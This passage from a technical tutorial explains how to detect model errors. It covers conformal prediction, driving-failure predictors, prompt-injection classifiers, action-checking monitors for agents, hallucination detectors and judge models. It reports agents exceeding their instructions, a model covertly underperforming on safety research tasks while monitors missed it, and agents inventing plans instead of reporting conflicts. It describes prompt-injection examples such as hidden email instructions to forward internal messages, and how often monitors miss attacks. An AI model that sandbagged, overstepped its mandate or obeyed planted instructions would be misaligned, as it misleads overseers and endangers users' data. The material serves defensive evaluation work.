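If the team tolerates a 5% error rate, it chooses 0.8, the lowest threshold in the table with a risk below 5%. But the 3% risk at that threshold is estimated from 24 errors and could be too low by chance, so the team can compute an upper bound on the true risk that holds with 95% confidence for all four thresholds at once. For 0.8, the bound is about 4.7%, so the threshold passes. With only 200 labelled cases and about the same estimated risk, the bound would be about 8%, and the threshold would fail.

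Gogulapati applies this method to 315 rules, which combine five scores, 21 thresholds for each score and three sizes of labelled sample. He first fixes the candidate thresholds on separate data, then picks the one that accepts the most cases while keeping the upper bound on the error rate within the target. With a 5% target and 1,000 labelled images, the entropy score accepted 85% of the test images, and 2.1% of those answers were wrong. The error rate was well below the target because the bound has to allow for sampling error in all 315 rules. With that many rules, even a threshold that accepts 170 labelled images with no errors narrowly fails. With 250 labelled images, no threshold passed for the feature distance or the combination of three scores.

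The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and future inputs are drawn independently from the same population, so drift can break it. Even when the guarantee holds, the error rate in a small group can be higher than the rate among all accepted answers.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. For a classifier, one common version works as follows:

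1. For each of n labelled cases, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class.
2. Choose a tolerated miss rate α, and find the value q at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when these scores are in ascending order.
3. For a new input, include every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 labelled cases and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.80, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.20. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the set contains the first two classes. The software can accept inputs whose set contains exactly one class and flag the rest.

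The method assumes that the old cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanged population are exchangeable. If the cases are exchangeable, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the first 90 at least 90% of the time. This holds for any model, but a bad model produces large sets.

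The 90% is an average over all inputs, and the rate can be lower among the inputs the software accepts. If half of the sets contain one class and the larger sets always include the correct answer, all the misses fall among the single-class sets, and up to 20% of those can be wrong. A team that wants to limit errors among accepted answers should instead use the bound on risk from selective prediction.

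The same ranking argument can be used to set an alarm threshold from a system's successful runs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. As long as conditions have not changed, the chance of an alarm during a successful run is at most α. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the detector will catch.

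### Predicting when a simulated car will leave the road

In a driving system, one wrong steering angle may do no harm, but a series can take the car off the road. A useful detector must raise the alarm early enough for a driver or safety system to react. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues built such a detector, SelfOracle, and tested it in a driving simulator (*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2019).

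SelfOracle uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained it on camera images from normal drives in sunny weather, so it rebuilds similar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. Each image's score is the average squared difference between its pixels and those of the rebuilt image. The software averages this error over several frames so that one odd frame does not cause an alarm. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a curve for positive values with a long right tail, to the errors from normal drives. They then chose the value that only 5% or 1% of normal errors should exceed.

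They ran three driving models on three tracks, in normal conditions and with darkness, rain, snow and fog. SelfOracle had to raise an alarm within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The results for its best-known variant were:

| Threshold setting | Failures detected | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions |
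|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% for the 77% detection rate, but its detailed results show that the 77% comes from the 5% setting. At that setting, only 28% of the alarms in altered conditions came before a failure. An earlier method, DeepRoad, detected 33% of the failures with a similar false alarm rate.

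Stocco and colleagues also report that predictions remained useful up to six seconds ahead. They warn that this may be partly due to the tracks, where bad weather built up gradually and was always present to some degree. The autoencoder may have detected heavy rain, in which crashes were more common, rather than an approaching error. If so, the alarm in a real car might sound minutes too early or on a drive that ends safely.

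Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared SelfOracle with ensembles on 265 simulated failures. Each model in the ensemble predicts a steering angle, and the score is the variance of these predictions. These are the averages over warning times of one, two and three seconds:

| Detector | Precision | Failures detected | Time per image |
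|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 models | 78% | 94% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 models | 96% | 94% | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 12.8 ms |

Every method detected fewer failures when it had to warn earlier. The ensemble of 50 detected all the failures one second ahead but only 84% of them three seconds ahead, and SelfOracle's rate fell from 94% to 64%. The ensembles and SelfOracle differed most on driving models that the researchers had deliberately made faulty and run in sunny weather. SelfOracle detected only 57% of these failures, probably because the weather and the road were normal inputs for its autoencoder, while the ensemble of five detected 92%.

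These figures favour the ensembles somewhat. The researchers tried many configurations and reported the best ones at their best thresholds, without testing them on separate data. They counted false alarms only on normal drives, which helps explain why SelfOracle's precision is so much higher than in the original study. The ensembles also scored recordings of cars that other models had driven. The test therefore shows that a group of healthy models can detect when another car is heading for a failure, but not that an ensemble can predict its own failures equally well.

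Similar detectors now exist for robots. In *LM-X* (2026), the model that controls the robot also estimates its own uncertainty, and that estimate must rise rapidly three times in a row to trigger an alarm. The researchers set the threshold so that 10% of successful runs would trigger a false alarm. The first alarm then came an average of 1.54 seconds before the failure, which may be enough time to stop a robot arm but not to call a person.

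## Detecting inputs crafted to mislead the model

Most of the detectors described so far rely on the assumption that nobody chooses inputs to defeat them. A thief with a stolen card, however, looks for payments that the fraud model scores too low. The model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on his payments, and the guarantees behind selective and conformal prediction do not cover them. He may also learn how a detector responds, so a team has to decide whether to tell a caller about an alarm.

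An *adversarial example* is an input with small changes intended to mislead a model. For instance, someone might change the pixels of a cat photograph by amounts too small to see, causing a classifier to label it a toaster.

A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in text that a language model reads while doing another task. For example, a recipe page might contain an instruction for AI assistants to answer in rhyme, written in white text on a white background. A user who asks for a summary of the recipe could then get one in rhyme. The same technique can do harm if the model controls an agent. In an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), an email contains a hidden instruction for an agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address.

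### Comparing predictions before and after simplification

Adversarial changes are often small and finely tuned, so making the input coarser may destroy them. Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, use this to detect altered images. Their software runs the model on the original image, simplifies the image, runs the model again and compares the two sets of class probabilities:

score = Σ |p_k(original) − p_k(simplified)|

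The score runs from 0 to 2, and the detector flags the image if it exceeds a threshold. One way to simplify an image is to reduce the number of colour levels. With 8 levels of grey instead of 256, pixels of 130 and 133 get the same value. Another is to smooth each pixel towards its neighbours. Here is a made-up example with three classes:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Toaster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
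| Ordinary cat | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | |
| Ordinary cat, simplified | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Altered cat | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 | |
| Altered cat, simplified | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.48 |

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 review, describes a variant that flags an image only if the predicted class changes. This variant needs no threshold, but it misses large changes in confidence that leave the class the same.

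Different simplifications work against different attacks, so a team may combine several and use the largest score. Each one adds another run of the model, so three simplifications quadruple the computation, although running them in parallel can limit the extra delay. The share of ordinary images that the detector wrongly blocks depends on the threshold. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) tests the method on 12,000 images, half ordinary and half altered, which is far from the mix in live traffic.

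The method needs a simplification that hardly affects ordinary inputs. Such a simplification is easy to find for photographs but harder for payments. Rounding €49.99 to €50 might remove a thief's adjustment or a real sign of fraud.

### Classifiers trained on known attacks

A team can also collect known attacks and ordinary inputs and train a classifier to tell them apart. For language models, such a classifier screens the user's prompt, and often each document, email or tool result, before the main model reads it. It returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score is too high, the software can drop the text, add a warning or stop the task.

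These classifiers are usually small. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen, and all but one had fewer than 600 million parameters, so they should add little delay compared with the model they protect. They process between 512 and 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so a long document may need several passes.

Classifiers that detect prompt injection vary widely in their error rates. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested two built on the same network. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of the injections hidden in outside content. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

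Liu measured what such errors cost an agent. He replayed the correct tool calls for 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated office and banking environment, which gave him 339 tool results that were certain to be harmless. He then planted attacks in the environment, repeated the calls and labelled every result that changed as an injection. He did the same in τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and also used BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with attacks inserted. These are the results for six of the detectors. The first two columns use each detector's default threshold, and the last three use a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on the set in question:

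| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Caught in AgentDojo | Caught in τ-bench | Caught in BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3% | 74% | 91% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, larger version) | 0.6% | 2% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 18% | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| PIGuard | 30% | 60% | 2% | 53% | 95% |
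| ProtectAI v2 | 30% | 69% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.7% |

A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its tool results. Tasks have about 3.5 results each, so flagging 30% of results blocks well over half of the tasks. The harmless results that PIGuard flagged include a message confirming a password change, which it gave the maximum score of 1.00.

A team that chose its detector by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which caught almost nothing in AgentDojo. PIGuard's published training data explain the difference. They include 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, though none with the attacks used in the test. They also include 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52% of the tool results containing those 53 attacks and 56% of those containing the other nine, so training on an attack's wording did not help it detect the attack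 in a new format. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results but not on any of these attacks, did best in both agent environments.

Changing the format of a detector's input can reduce false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's results, PIGuard's false alarm rate fell from 20% to 7%, and it still caught about 74% of injections at its default threshold. When the threshold was set for a 1% false alarm rate, however, it caught only 3%.

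A general-purpose language model can do the same screening if the software gives it the user's request and the tool result and asks whether the result is meant to make the agent do something else. Liu tried two such models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. At a 1% false alarm rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of injections in the agent environments, fewer than the best small classifiers caught. They are also much larger than those classifiers, and the software had to run one on every tool result. Results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Fomin tested four wordings, and one model's detection rate ranged from 11% with 1.4% false alarms to 93% with 18.9% false alarms.

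Results on fixed sets of attacks overstate how well a detector protects against attackers who adapt to it. Liu therefore calls his detection rates upper bounds. Fixed sets also become outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two older injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them. On a newer set of 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor. These figures measure the model's resistance with its safeguards on, so they do not show how much any one detector contributes.

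### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests. A million requests then produce 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 1% of the alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Few published tests are large enough to show such a low rate. If a detector raises no alarm on n harmless cases, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless cases without an alarm. Horizon-Labs raised no alarms on 339 results, which is compatible with an actual rate of 0.9%, and it flagged 0.7% of the harmless results in τ-bench. *PVDetector* (2026) uses a sample of 100 requests to set its threshold so that at most 1% of harmless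 requests raise an alarm. With a sample that small, the actual rate could easily be 3%.

False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because the software screens many tool results for each task. At a 1% false alarm rate, a task with 50 tool results has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists interrupted work, less trust in the safeguard and extra operating costs as consequences of wrong blocks. The harm depends on what the software does after an alarm. Dropping a tool result can ruin a task, whereas adding a warning to the result may do almost no harm.

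### Checking an agent's actions against the request

Another approach is to ignore the suspicious text and examine what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a detector for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. It works in three steps:

1. Fixed rules let low-risk actions through, such as reading files or editing code inside the user's project.
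2. For any other action, a language model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the proposed one. It answers with a single word, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the same model examines the action again and reasons about it before deciding.

The software removes the agent's explanations and all tool results from the checking model's input. If text on a web page causes the agent to try to send passwords to an outside address, the checking model, which never receives that text, can still block the action because the user did not ask for it. Removing the explanations also prevents the agent's arguments from leading the checking model to approve an action.

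On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the single-word check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. Most actions get only the single-word check, which limits the delay, although Anthropic gives no times in milliseconds. The second check also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The full process missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model flagged the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user, for example by treating a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

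After a blocked action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer in the same session. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry, so this detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are wrong.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval with a later version of the detector. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the detector blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but Claude Code's users also approve 97% of permission requests. In a separate exercise with synthetic attacks, the detector's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after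 Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared some of the successful attacks.

Gusto, a company that uses the system, sees at least one block in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the detector is useful. A false alarm rate of 0.4% per tool call would produce the same figure in harmless sessions of about 26 calls, so the figure is weak evidence of how many attacks or mistakes the detector stops.

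### Detectors as one layer of protection

Claude's products can combine both approaches. One detector screens tool results before the model acts on them, and another checks the actions that follow. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports how often attacks succeeded with and without these detectors. The first three tests use only the screening of tool results, and the browser test uses both:

| Test | Successful attempts without detectors | With detectors | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with |
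|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 9.3% | 2.1% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.6% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

In the coding tests, screening stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But the stronger attacker had 200 attempts per scenario and still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get so many attempts or the chance to practise on the exact scenario. All the successful coding attacks were on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a separate safety filter diverts a request. The benefit also depends on the model. For Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning, screening lowered the stronger attacker's success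 rate only from 19.5% to 15.8%. The card does not give false alarm rates for these tests, so readers cannot weigh the attacks stopped against the false alarms.

A low attack success rate with detectors switched on may have little to do with the detectors. Anthropic commissioned a test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without the extra safeguards, the average success rate against the company's latest models was only 0.09%, so there was almost nothing left for the detectors to stop. In the same test, the effect of Auto-review, OpenAI's check on its coding agent's commands, was easier to see. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. VentureBeat reports a larger effect from Anthropic's May 2026 tests of Opus 4.8 in a browser, where safeguards reduced the success rate from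 31.5% to 0.5%.

Imperfect detectors can be useful in combination because no single one has to stop every attack. If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 4% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 20% get through. Anthropic's design makes shared misses less likely because the action check never reads the text that misled the agent.

Limited permissions protect against attacks that every detector misses. An agent that cannot send email cannot forward private messages, whatever instructions it reads. If the card company lets an agent issue refunds of at most €50, a successful injection can cost the company at most €50 per refund, and a daily limit would cap the total. Liu likewise recommends detectors as a filter to supplement defences built into the system, not replace them.

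Developers already combine these measures. OpenAI's system card for o3 Operator, a browser agent released in 2025, describes a detector that reads the current screenshot and pauses the agent if it finds suspicious activity. The agent also asks the user to confirm final actions, and the user has to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses a detector called Prompt Shields together with FIDES, a system that prevents injections by controlling how information flows through an agent. Controlling information flow doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it avoids the base-rate problem, but strict limits can prevent an agent from doing legitimate work.

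## Checking language model answers and agent runs

A language model can also give a wrong answer to an ordinary question, which detectors for crafted inputs aren't designed to catch. Suppose the card company adds an assistant that answers customers' questions from its policy documents. A customer asks how long she has to dispute a payment, and the correct answer is 120 days. "You have 120 days" and "Any time in the 120 days after the payment" are both right, and "about four months" may be good enough, depending on why she asks.

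The company can compare a fraud score with a label, but it cannot list every acceptable wording of an answer. Counting the words that an answer shares with a reference answer doesn't help much, because "You can dispute it within 120 days" and "You cannot dispute it within 120 days" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Pandey similarly objects to ROUGE and BERTScore, two common measures of similarity to a reference text, because an agent's correct outputs can vary. Live questions rarely come with a reference answer, and a long answer can mix true claims with false ones. Researchers call a plausible statement that is false or unsupported a *hallucination*.

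### Format and rule checks

Checks written in ordinary code take the least compute. If other software uses the model's output, a parser can test whether every required field is present and has the right type. *AlphaEval* (2026), which evaluates agents on tasks from real businesses, reports that some reasonable analyses scored poorly only because the next program could not use their format.

Code can also check facts against an authoritative record, where one exists. A lookup in a case database would have exposed the six invented cases in the New York brief. Bajaj notes that Air Canada had no component that compared the chatbot's claims with a live database of the airline's policies. The card company could extract every period and amount from an answer and require each to appear in the relevant policy. This would catch "60 days", but it would miss the error in "120 days after delivery" if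 the 120 days start at payment.

A rule can sometimes test a whole solution. *AlphaEval* gave agents a purchasing problem that had no solution because its constraints conflicted. Most responses offered an invented "best effort" plan instead of reporting the conflict. Such a plan can pass every format check, but code that tests each constraint would reject it.

### Support in the retrieved documents

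Many assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model together with the question. A detector can then compare the answer with these passages:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. For each claim, use a natural language inference (NLI) model to predict whether the passages imply it, contradict it or do neither.
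3. Flag the answer if too many claims lack support.

An answer can have full support and still be wrong, or be right without any support:

| Retrieved passage | Answer | Supported | Correct | Faulty part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy, 120 days | 120 days | Yes | Yes | None |
| Current policy, 120 days | 60 days | No | No | Generation |
| Old policy, 90 days | 90 days | Yes | No | Retrieval |
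| Page about card limits | 120 days | No | Yes | Retrieval |

The support check passes the wrong answer in the third row. In the fourth row, the model answered correctly from its training data, so checking only the final answer would miss the failed search. Naveed and colleagues therefore recommend measuring retrieval and generation separately. Otherwise a team cannot tell whether a poor answer came from missing passages, irrelevant passages or misuse of good ones.

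To test retrieval, the team can collect a few hundred real questions, mark the passage that answers each one, and count how often the search finds it. To test generation, it can give the model the correct passages and count the correct answers. Suppose retrieval succeeds 90% of the time and generation 95%. If an answer is right only when both succeed, and their failures are independent, 85.5% of answers are right. A perfect language model would raise this to 90% and a perfect search to 95%, so the team has more to gain by improving the search first. A simpler check, on the age of the newest document, can detect a search index that has stopped updating.

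If there are no trusted passages, the detector has to search for evidence itself. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and model calls. Checking claims this way is too slow to do while the model is writing its answer.

### Agreement between repeated samples

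A detector can also work without documents by asking the model the same question several times. A model that has learned the answer tends to repeat it, whereas a model that is guessing tends to vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this to find *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The method works as follows:

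1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model or an NLI model can test this.
3. Estimate the probability p_c of each group. The standard version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group. A simpler version uses the group's share of the ten answers.
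4. Compute the *semantic entropy*, SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c.
5. Flag the question if the entropy is above a threshold.

Suppose that six of the assistant's answers mean 120 days, three mean 90 days and one means 60 days. Then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of "120 days" would also give 2.30.

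In tests of six models on five sets of questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for separating wrong answers from right ones. Entropy without grouping scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70. The simpler version of semantic entropy, which only counts answers, did about as well as the standard one.

The grouping step can make mistakes. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The software put them in different groups and so flagged a correct answer.

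Long answers require more sampling to check. One study split biographies into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. With two questions per claim, checking an answer with 20 claims this way would require 120 extra samples.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. If the assistant learned an outdated 90-day rule, all ten answers may be "90 days", which gives an entropy of 0, the same as for a reliable correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover such errors. These errors are fairly common, at least in small models. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) sampled ten answers per question from the eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3 8B. All ten were identical for about 12% of the model's hallucinations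 on one dataset.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared errors that were the same in all 15 samples with errors that varied between samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, where 0.50 is guessing. The low scores were almost guaranteed, because the researchers selected the repeated errors on the basis that the samples agreed. Their results for different model sizes are more informative. As models grew from one billion to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Semantic entropy may therefore miss a larger share of the errors in better models, although the study did not test today's leading models.

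Li, Dai and Li train the model to give more diverse answers so that it repeats the same error less often. This raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 3 8B from 0.78 to 0.82 on trivia questions and from 0.71 to 0.76 on reading questions. These gains are modest for a method that requires changing the deployed model.

### Probes on internal activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it writes each token. Obeso and colleagues built probes to detect invented names, dates and citations:

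1. They asked language models for long, detailed answers.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, marked each name, date or other entity as supported or unsupported.
3. They trained a probe to predict these marks with p = σ(w·h + b). Here h is the list of activations in a late layer, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.
4. An entity's score is the highest p among its tokens.

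The language model computes h anyway, so the probe can flag a name as soon as it appears, at almost no extra cost. A stronger version also trains small adjustments to the model's layers, but these can change its answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, with thresholds that gave 10% false alarms, the detectors caught these shares of the unsupported entities or wrong answers:

| Detector | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia answers |
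|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 26% | 55% |
| Probe | 65% | 65% | 86% |
| Probe with adjusted layers | 72% | 71% | 95% |

On the long factual answers, the AUROC was 0.71 for semantic entropy, 0.87 for the simple probe and 0.90 for the stronger one.

A false alarm rate of 10% is too high for most uses. Suppose an answer contains 40 entities, two of them invented. On average, the stronger probe flags 1.4 invented entities and 3.8 real ones, so about 27% of its alarms are correct. The researchers call the probes too unreliable for production. When they used the probes to withhold doubtful answers, they reduced errors meaningfully but also lost about half of the correct answers. A probe for invented entities can also miss a false relation between real ones, such as an answer that credits a real judge with another judge's opinion.

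A company that rents a model through an online service usually cannot read the model's activations, but it can pass the finished answer through an open model and probe that model's activations instead. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, using a probe on another model's text typically lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04.

A second model can also help detect repeated errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. For repeated errors by Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, adding a probe on a second model raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87.

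Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. These are some of the AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detector | Questions | Answers from retrieved text | Summaries | Code | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Contradictions between samples | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
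| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| PRISM (probe) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

*Perplexity* measures how improbable the tokens in an answer were on average, based on the model's own probabilities. It can be computed from a single answer, yet it beat semantic entropy on everything except code.

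Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the original study. One reason may be that OpenHalDet uses five samples instead of ten. OpenHalDet also includes multiple-choice questions and questions with a source text, whereas Farquhar and colleagues removed the source texts to make the models guess more often. However, *BEACON* (2026) also measured an AUROC of only 0.60 for semantic entropy alone. Its detector combines 31 signals, including semantic entropy, and reached 0.82 in its best run.

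The two probes had the advantage of training on labelled answers from the same datasets. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, a classifier of this kind did worse on questions that differed from its training questions. A probe therefore suits a team with labelled answers from its own users, and a team without them can start with perplexity. Neither works well on summaries, where no detector scored above 0.70 with any of the four main models tested.

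### Judge models

A *judge model* is a language model that grades another model's output. It receives the question, the answer and written criteria, often with source documents, and returns a score or a verdict. It can assess qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as whether an answer addresses the customer's real problem. But it adds another model call, and *HalluScan* (2026) warns that a judge is also prone to hallucinate.

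The share of cases on which a judge agrees with people can be misleading. If 10% of answers are bad, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect human grader 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Two graders who each flag a random 10% of answers agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. An observed agreement of 94% then gives a kappa of 0.67.

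Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used a judge to label failures in records of agents' work. The judge's agreement with human experts, measured by kappa, was 0.58 when it had only instructions and 0.77 when it also had labelled examples. Adding examples is therefore an easy way to improve the judge, though it still agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other (0.88).

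Obeso and colleagues checked the judge that labelled their training data. Its labels matched a human's on 84% of 50 entities, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 71% to 92%. They also planted 904 errors in text from Wikipedia. The judge found 81% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

Language models used as judges also have systematic biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-4 made the same choice only 65% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped. When an answer was padded with a reworded copy of its own list, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Some judges also seemed to favour their own answers, but there was too little data to be sure. These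 models are now old, so the figures provide little evidence about current judges. A team can run the same tests on its own judge by swapping the order of answers and padding some of them.

To calibrate a judge, a team can have people grade a random sample of live answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample gives the share r of bad answers that the judge flags and the share f of good answers that it flags wrongly. The team can then correct the judge's overall count:

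true share of bad answers = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

For the planted errors, r is 0.81 and f is 0.16. If a judge with these rates flags 20% of entities, the formula gives a true share of about 6%. The result is sensitive to f. The true share would be 9% if f were 0.14 and 3% if f were 0.18. The human sample therefore needs many good answers as well as bad ones. The team also has to measure both rates again when it changes the judge's instructions or when the provider updates the judge.

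### Errors that build up over an agent's steps

If an agent's errors are independent and it is right 99% of the time at each step, it completes a 20-step task without error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 50-step task about 61% of the time. To complete 95% of 20-step tasks without error, it would have to be right about 99.7% of the time at each step.

These figures assume that the agent never corrects a mistake. If a detector caught 80% of errors as they happened, and the agent always fixed those, the rate of uncorrected errors would fall from 1% to 0.2% per step. The agent would then complete 96% of 20-step tasks correctly. But if the detector also flagged 1% of correct steps, about 18% of error-free runs would contain at least one false alarm.

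An early mistake can also spread through later steps that each pass their own checks, as it did when Pandey's system matched the wrong client. In one *AlphaEval* task, an agent misidentified the first day of a series of medical visits and so got the dates of all the later visits wrong.

### Why the final answer is not enough

Suppose an agent at the card company tells a customer, "I have refunded the duplicate charge of €40." The message is polite and clear, and it may be true. But the *trace* (the ordered record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results) might show that the agent skipped the identity check, or that the refund tool returned an error and no money moved. Naveed and colleagues list other problems that a good final answer can hide, including loops, unnecessary tool calls and partly completed tasks.

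Code can check many of these:

- The required steps are present and in the right order, such as an identity check before a refund.
- The arguments of each tool call are valid and within limits.
- The agent has not made the same call several times without any change in the result.
- A successful tool result exists for every action that the final message claims.

A judge model can read the rest of the trace, and a separate detector can screen tool results for prompt injection. Other failures are visible only across many runs. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI compared matched tasks and found that one of its models did worse on those presented as safety research. The company's monitors mostly missed the drop.

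Pandey describes seven failures of production systems and proposes a signal for each:

| Failure | Signal to track |
|---|---|
| An early mistake spreads through later steps | Steps with low confidence whose output later steps use |
| A tool returns old or partial data in a valid format | Share of tool responses that are incomplete |
| Outputs narrow to a few repeated patterns | Diversity of outputs and share of repeats |
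| The same request gets different decisions through different channels | Agreement between paired requests |
| The decision is right but the explanation is wrong | Change in the decision when the supposedly important input is removed |
| The system skips steps under heavy load | Correlation between latency and decision quality |
| The system improves a measured goal at the expense of the real one | Delayed outcomes, such as whether customers stay |

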